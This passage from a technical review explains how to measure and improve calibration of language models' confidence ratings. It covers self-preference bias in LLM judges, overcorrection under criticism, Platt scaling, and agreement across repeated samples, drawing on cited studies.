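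Telling the model to ignore the earlier result worked in one test and failed in another. With that warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.43%, whether or not the wrong label was present. On the summary, the previous score lowered the rating by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Deleting old scores from the prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

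In these experiments, the models judged text by other authors, and all the previous scores were low, so the results don't show whether a high earlier self-rating would raise a later one.

### Text that the rater finds familiar

Even with no scores or author labels in the prompt, the answer is in the model's own style. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had models choose the better of two chat replies and compared their choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The paper's measure of self-preference is the difference between these rates, 0.520.

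"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" proposes that models favour text they find predictable. It measures this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token. In most of the open models it tested, low perplexity predicted a favourable judgment more strongly than it did in people. At equal perplexity, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. The paper couldn't test this in GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't release the probabilities. If this explanation is right, a fresh context removes only part of the bias, because the model will still find its own wording predictable.

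Later studies suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with others of similarly low perplexity. Self-preference remained clear on programming problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but almost vanished on health questions (1.03).

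Familiarity also can't explain why a label would change the score of identical text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the author, and 4.60 when it named another model. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness.

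*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports contrary results on both points. Each of its medical judges ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing who had written the answers reduced this bias by about 8%. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it's hard to say which result would apply to a given self-rating. A developer should leave out author labels because they can shift scores, but shouldn't expect this to remove self-preference.

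The medical judges also favoured answers from a related model about as much as their own. A developer who uses a second model to rate answers should therefore choose one from a different family. The judges in these studies were not asked how likely an answer was to be correct, and their preference for one answer over another may be partly a matter of taste. To check whether style affects a self-rating, a developer could have another model reword the saved answers without changing their content, then repeat the test. If the ratings fell for wrong answers but changed little for right ones, that would suggest the model had been missing mistakes because the wording was familiar.

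### When the correction goes too far

A separated rater can also end up underconfident, especially if the prompt contains criticism. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B overreacted when its fictional adviser disagreed. With its first answer hidden, it changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. If the model's answer is right, the adviser disagrees 30% of the time. If it is wrong, the adviser disagrees 70% of the time. The model's confidence should therefore become

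0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

The justified fall in confidence is 0.17. A fall 2.58 times as large is 0.43 (calculated before rounding) and leaves the model's confidence at 0.37. The model should have kept its answer with less confidence, but it now rates the other option as more likely.

The figure of 2.58 is an average over advisers of different accuracy, so it may not be exact for an adviser who is right 70% of the time. But the rates at which Gemma changed its answer show the same problem. An ideal reasoner switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched more than half the time at much higher levels of confidence:

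| Accuracy of the dissenting adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time provides no information, yet Gemma usually abandoned an answer it held with 75% confidence when such an adviser disagreed. Agreement moved its confidence by nearly the right amount, 1.095 times as far as it should move under Bayes' rule. *Not One Belief* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in conversations, where P(True) responded mainly to contradiction and hardly moved when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer.

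Showing Gemma its answer partly hid this overreaction. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's final confidence was 30 points too low with the answer hidden and about 9 points too high with it visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by more than the criticism lowered it. A developer who hides the answer and adds a critic may therefore replace overconfidence with greater underconfidence.

Prompts that tell a model to doubt itself carry the same risk. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), a study of models that read images, tests one prompt that includes "I don't think your answer is right" before the request for a rating, and another with a threat of punishment for wrong answers given with certainty. If a developer adds such a sentence to every request, it gives no evidence about any particular answer and should not affect the ratings, but a model might still lower them all.

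In the invented example, a prompt like this might reduce the average rating from 0.95 to 0.60 for right answers and from 0.90 to 0.55 for wrong ones. The overall average would be 0.585, which is 11.5 points below the model's accuracy, and the averages for right and wrong answers would still be only 0.05 apart. If the prompt lowered the model's confidence in right answers more than in wrong ones, AUROC would fall as well. A neutral request to check whether the answer is right is safer than one that implies a mistake, and the test should include the average rating of the right answers, because overcorrection shows there first.

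### Rescaling on past results

If the only problem is that the model's ratings are too high, a developer can leave the prompt alone and correct the ratings afterwards. The simplest correction is to subtract a constant, but overconfidence often varies with the rating. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models newly generated reasoning questions. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence corresponded to a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. If answers rated 100% were right 85% of the time, those rated 90% would be right only about 60% of the time. Subtracting 15 points from every rating would correct the 100% ratings but leave the 90% ratings about 15 points too high.

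Platt scaling handles this better. It converts each rating p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a slope a and a shift b to answers already marked right or wrong:

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b.

With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a rating of 95% becomes 62%. Temperature scaling is a simpler version without the shift. It can move a rating of 95% towards 50% but never below it, so it fails when a model is highly confident and usually wrong. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) before and after each correction. The first row comes from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* and the others from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026).

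| Model and questions | No correction | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science exams | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

These improvements are large and easy to get, but they are weak evidence that the ratings are useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that rescaling brought ECE close to zero even for the scores that contained the least information. A correction can achieve a low ECE by moving every rating close to the model's overall accuracy, which is known from the marked answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports the same problem, with calibration errors often falling from above 0.40 to below 0.03 while Brier scores stayed high.

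Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the ratings in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, may merge different ratings. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3. If a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, no correction can separate those answers. On one set of questions in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

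A correction may also stop working when the questions change. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested this with a separate system trained to estimate other models' uncertainty. On subjects absent from the training data, the system's ECE was 0.271, and it lost its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Platt scaling on about 100 marked answers from the new subjects reduced the ECE to 0.050 but didn't restore the ranking ability.

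Rescaling is therefore a poor substitute for a separation that raises AUROC, but it works well after one. A developer can choose the arrangement with the highest AUROC, then fit Platt scaling to half of the marked answers and measure ECE on the rest.

*REHEARSE* (2025) instead puts examples of the model's earlier confidence ratings into the prompt, with scores for how good they were. The model can use these to correct its tendency towards overconfidence. This may let it adjust its ratings by different amounts for different answers, which a fixed curve can't do. But the earlier ratings could also act as anchors, so the test should check whether new ratings drift towards them.

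### Asking for contrary reasons

In some experiments, people were better calibrated after writing down reasons against their answers, and a model can produce such reasons in the same reply as its rating. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the model could argue for and against its answer and raise its rating only if the supporting arguments are consistently stronger, or explain how the answer might be wrong before rating it. Neither proposal has measured results.

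The evidence from models is mostly indirect. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, considering how the opponent could win made models less overconfident. Considering alternatives had the same effect in the reasoning chains that Yoon and colleagues edited. Neither result shows that asking a model for contrary reasons after it answers helps it identify its wrong answers.

Asking the model for the strongest alternative to its answer may not work, for two reasons. The model still sees its answer and chain, so it may produce weak objections and dismiss them. A good objection could also have too much influence, as the dissenting adviser did. For the clock problem, asking for the strongest alternative to 12 and a reason for it might lead the model to 11. But the model would also produce an alternative when its answer was correct, and it would need to recognise that the alternative was worse. The AUROC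 on the saved answers would show whether it can.

### Agreement across independent answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times in separate contexts and use the share of answers that agree as the rating. The other answers aren't in context during any attempt, so they can't inflate the rating, although the model still commits to an answer within each attempt.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer. Members of a graduate computing class asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and maths questions, 50 times each. In 77% of cases on the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the same comparisons and was then wrong 36% of the time. When mini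 reasoned step by step in another part of the study, the figure was 28%.

The class wrote its own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. But Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions and one prompt, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did, though both were equally accurate. Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, and shuffling the options between attempts would reduce this effect. Models from different companies also chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance, so agreement between two providers' models isn't fully independent evidence either.

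On 50 of the science questions, Ding compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the strongest correlation with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 and 0.19), but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance. The average of all three had about the same correlation as agreement alone but a much lower ECE (0.13 instead of 0.30).

Combining agreement with stated confidence looks more promising in reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them on 17 sets of questions. Their combined rating is

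0.5 × share of answers that agree + 0.5 × average stated confidence in the most common answer.

If two attempts at the clock problem both give 12, with ratings of 95% and 85%, the combined rating is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95. If the second attempt gives 11 instead, the two answers tie and the method picks one at random. If it picks 12, the combined rating is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.73. The table shows the average AUROC.

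| Rating | Attempts | Maths | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two attempts with the combined rating did better than eight with either measure alone. Stated confidence seems to contain information that agreement lacks, even though the model can see its answer when it states its confidence. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because more attempts can change the most common answer, which is the one being rated. Del and colleagues also didn't compare the combined rating with one from a fresh context.

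A second attempt takes a whole new reasoning chain, often thousands of tokens, but so does a fresh rater that has to solve the problem again. A developer could compare the two on the saved answers with the same budget. To keep the comparison fair, the new attempt should count as evidence for or against the original answer instead of replacing it.
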